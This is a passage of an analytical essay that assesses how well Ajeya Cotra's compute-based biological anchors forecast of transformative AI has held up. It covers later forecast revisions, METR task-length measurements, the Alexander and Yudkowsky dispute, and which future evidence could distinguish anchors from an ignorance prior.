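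By 2025 Cotra had a median of 2031 or 2032 for a milestone substantially weaker than transformative AI, and even that soon looked too late. In January 2026 she predicted the length of software task that the best model would complete half the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Her median was 24 hours, compared with about five for the best model at the time. Within weeks METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative. In November she called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She reckoned that a naive extrapolation from it implies superintelligence within a year.

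Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues also changed their forecasts. They had published new ones less than three months before METR's assessment, and even the most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026, which is what they take METR's figures to imply.

| Forecast | Event | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's model, 2020 | Someone can afford to train transformative AI | 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 |
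| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI | 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040, 60% by 2050 |
| Cotra, 2025 | A weaker milestone | 25% by 2028, 50% by 2031 or 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |

The later forecasts mostly concern events that are easier to reach than an economic transformation, but the gap is too large for differing definitions to explain all of it. The 2020 model gave only about a 5% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2028.

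### Whether the forecast failed

Alexander concluded in 2026 that Cotra's framework was right but that one of its numbers, the rate of algorithmic progress, was badly wrong. As the framework assumed, improvement since 2020 came mainly from larger training runs, and better algorithms behaved like a multiplier on compute. He counted only two breaks in the trends, a jump in the growth of training runs around 2010 and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. Cotra already knew about the first, and he thought the second was too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude.

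Most of that record supports her decision to forecast AI from compute. It offers little support for the anchors, because anyone who combined the log-uniform prior with the same growth projections would have been just as right about scaling. Alexander's impression is that the anchors match how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but a requirement of 10^33 FLOP, the prior's median, would match that too.

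Cotra's 2022 revision also casts doubt on the diagnosis that only one number was wrong. She moved her median ten years earlier mostly by lowering the bar for transformative AI and shortening the horizon, both of which reduce the compute requirement. The next few years should show how much of the error was in that requirement. With her original distribution and the measured growth rate, the median date is 2032. If transformative AI arrives around then, the growth rate was the main mistake. If it arrives in 2028, effective compute will have reached only 10^31 to 10^33 FLOP, depending on whether the recent acceleration spreads and lasts. Her median requirement of 10^35.4 will then also have been two to four orders of magnitude too high.

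The LessWrong essay that compared Cotra with an economist forecasting alien landings rejected even this partial defence, arguing that reasoning models are exactly the sort of change Yudkowsky had expected. GPT-5 took less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation of OpenAI's models had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. Progress sped up anyway, because developers had found another way to use compute. A commenter replied that letting models think for longer had added about two years of progress at almost no expense, but that this could not continue because very long answers soon cost more than hiring a person.

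Epoch AI's index suggests that Alexander underrated the change. Three orders of magnitude is a small part of a range of twenty, but at the measured growth rate it corresponds to about three years, and current forecasts differ by little more than that. The change doesn't clearly vindicate Yudkowsky. He had doubted that scaled-up versions of GPT-3's design would get very far, but reasoning models are large language models with additional training. Alexander credited him with a broader argument, that AI would come sooner than Cotra thought either because deep learning succeeded quickly or because researchers found something better, and so far the first of these has happened.

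The essay's final argument was that a forecast should be judged by whether it was correct, and that Yudkowsky's was much better. That standard works for a forecaster who names a date, but Yudkowsky had said only that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median well before 2050. Nearly any arrival date in the next twenty years would fit that forecast.

A dispute in 2025 concerned the same point. Yudkowsky had called the 2050 median crazy in retrospect, and a critic objected that he kept leaving out the forecast's very wide error bars. The critic argued that if Yudkowsky's own median in 2021 had been 2040, he and Cotra barely disagreed, since he would have put 50% on arrival by that year and she put about 25%. Another participant defended Yudkowsky for going on the record, without agreeing that the forecast had been crazy.

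The critic is right that the gap was small by the log score. An arrival before 2040 would favour the 50% forecast by one bit, and a later arrival would favour the 25% forecast by a little more than half a bit. But a wrong median is excusable only to the extent that the forecast put probability on what happened. An arrival in 2028 would have been a one-in-twenty event under the 2020 model. It wouldn't refute a forecaster, who should expect such an event once in twenty forecasts, but anyone who used the forecast to decide how urgently to prepare would have prepared too little.

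Her rivals did worse, though. The superforecasters of 2022, for example, gave transformative AI less than a 4% chance of arriving by 2070. One forecaster who built on Cotra's model recalled going through her spreadsheet at the time, changing each input to a value that seemed more accurate, and getting a median of about 2030. This supports Alexander's view that the framework could have given a good answer, but also the complaint that whoever chose the inputs determined the answer.

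### What could still tell the forecasts apart

Much of the evidence from these six years fits the anchored forecast and the ignorance prior equally well. Both forecasts depend on outside estimates of how fast spending will rise, how quickly algorithms will improve and how much AI will speed up research.

The arrival of transformative AI would slightly favour either the anchors or the ignorance prior, depending on how much compute it took. Under Cotra's growth projection, an arrival in 2030 would have meant a requirement near 10^28 FLOP and favoured the prior by 1.3 bits. At the measured growth rate, 2030 corresponds to about 10^33 FLOP, and the same arrival would favour the anchors by half a bit. The prior would gain most from a requirement between 10^39 and 10^43 FLOP, since it now gives that range about 25% probability, compared with about 15% for the anchored distribution, but nobody is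 likely to find out soon whether the requirement is that high.

Evidence about training horizons could be more informative. Cotra's horizon is the amount of experience a model needs in training before it gets useful feedback. METR measures something different, the length of the tasks a model can complete. Alexander thought METR's measurements had already ruled out the shortest horizon, because models can do tasks that take people seconds, and even hours, without being transformative. But a model that learned mainly by predicting the next word and then completed twelve-hour tasks would be evidence that short-horizon training can produce the ability to do long tasks. The short-horizon anchor also puts the compute needed for a transformative model at around 10^31 FLOP, and 73% of its distribution still lies above the present level.

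This inference is less certain because developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing whole tasks. A commenter in the 2026 dispute estimated that this training takes between a thousand and a million times as much compute as next-word prediction for the same gain, and that it produces more uneven abilities. If further progress depends on this training, the longer horizons become more plausible.

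Either result would change Cotra's forecast. If all 65 percentage points that she gave to the three neural network anchors move to the short-horizon anchor, the chance that the next four orders of magnitude of compute are enough rises from 26% to 38%. If they all move to the long-horizon anchor, it falls to 14%. Under the log-uniform prior, the chance stays at 25% in both cases.
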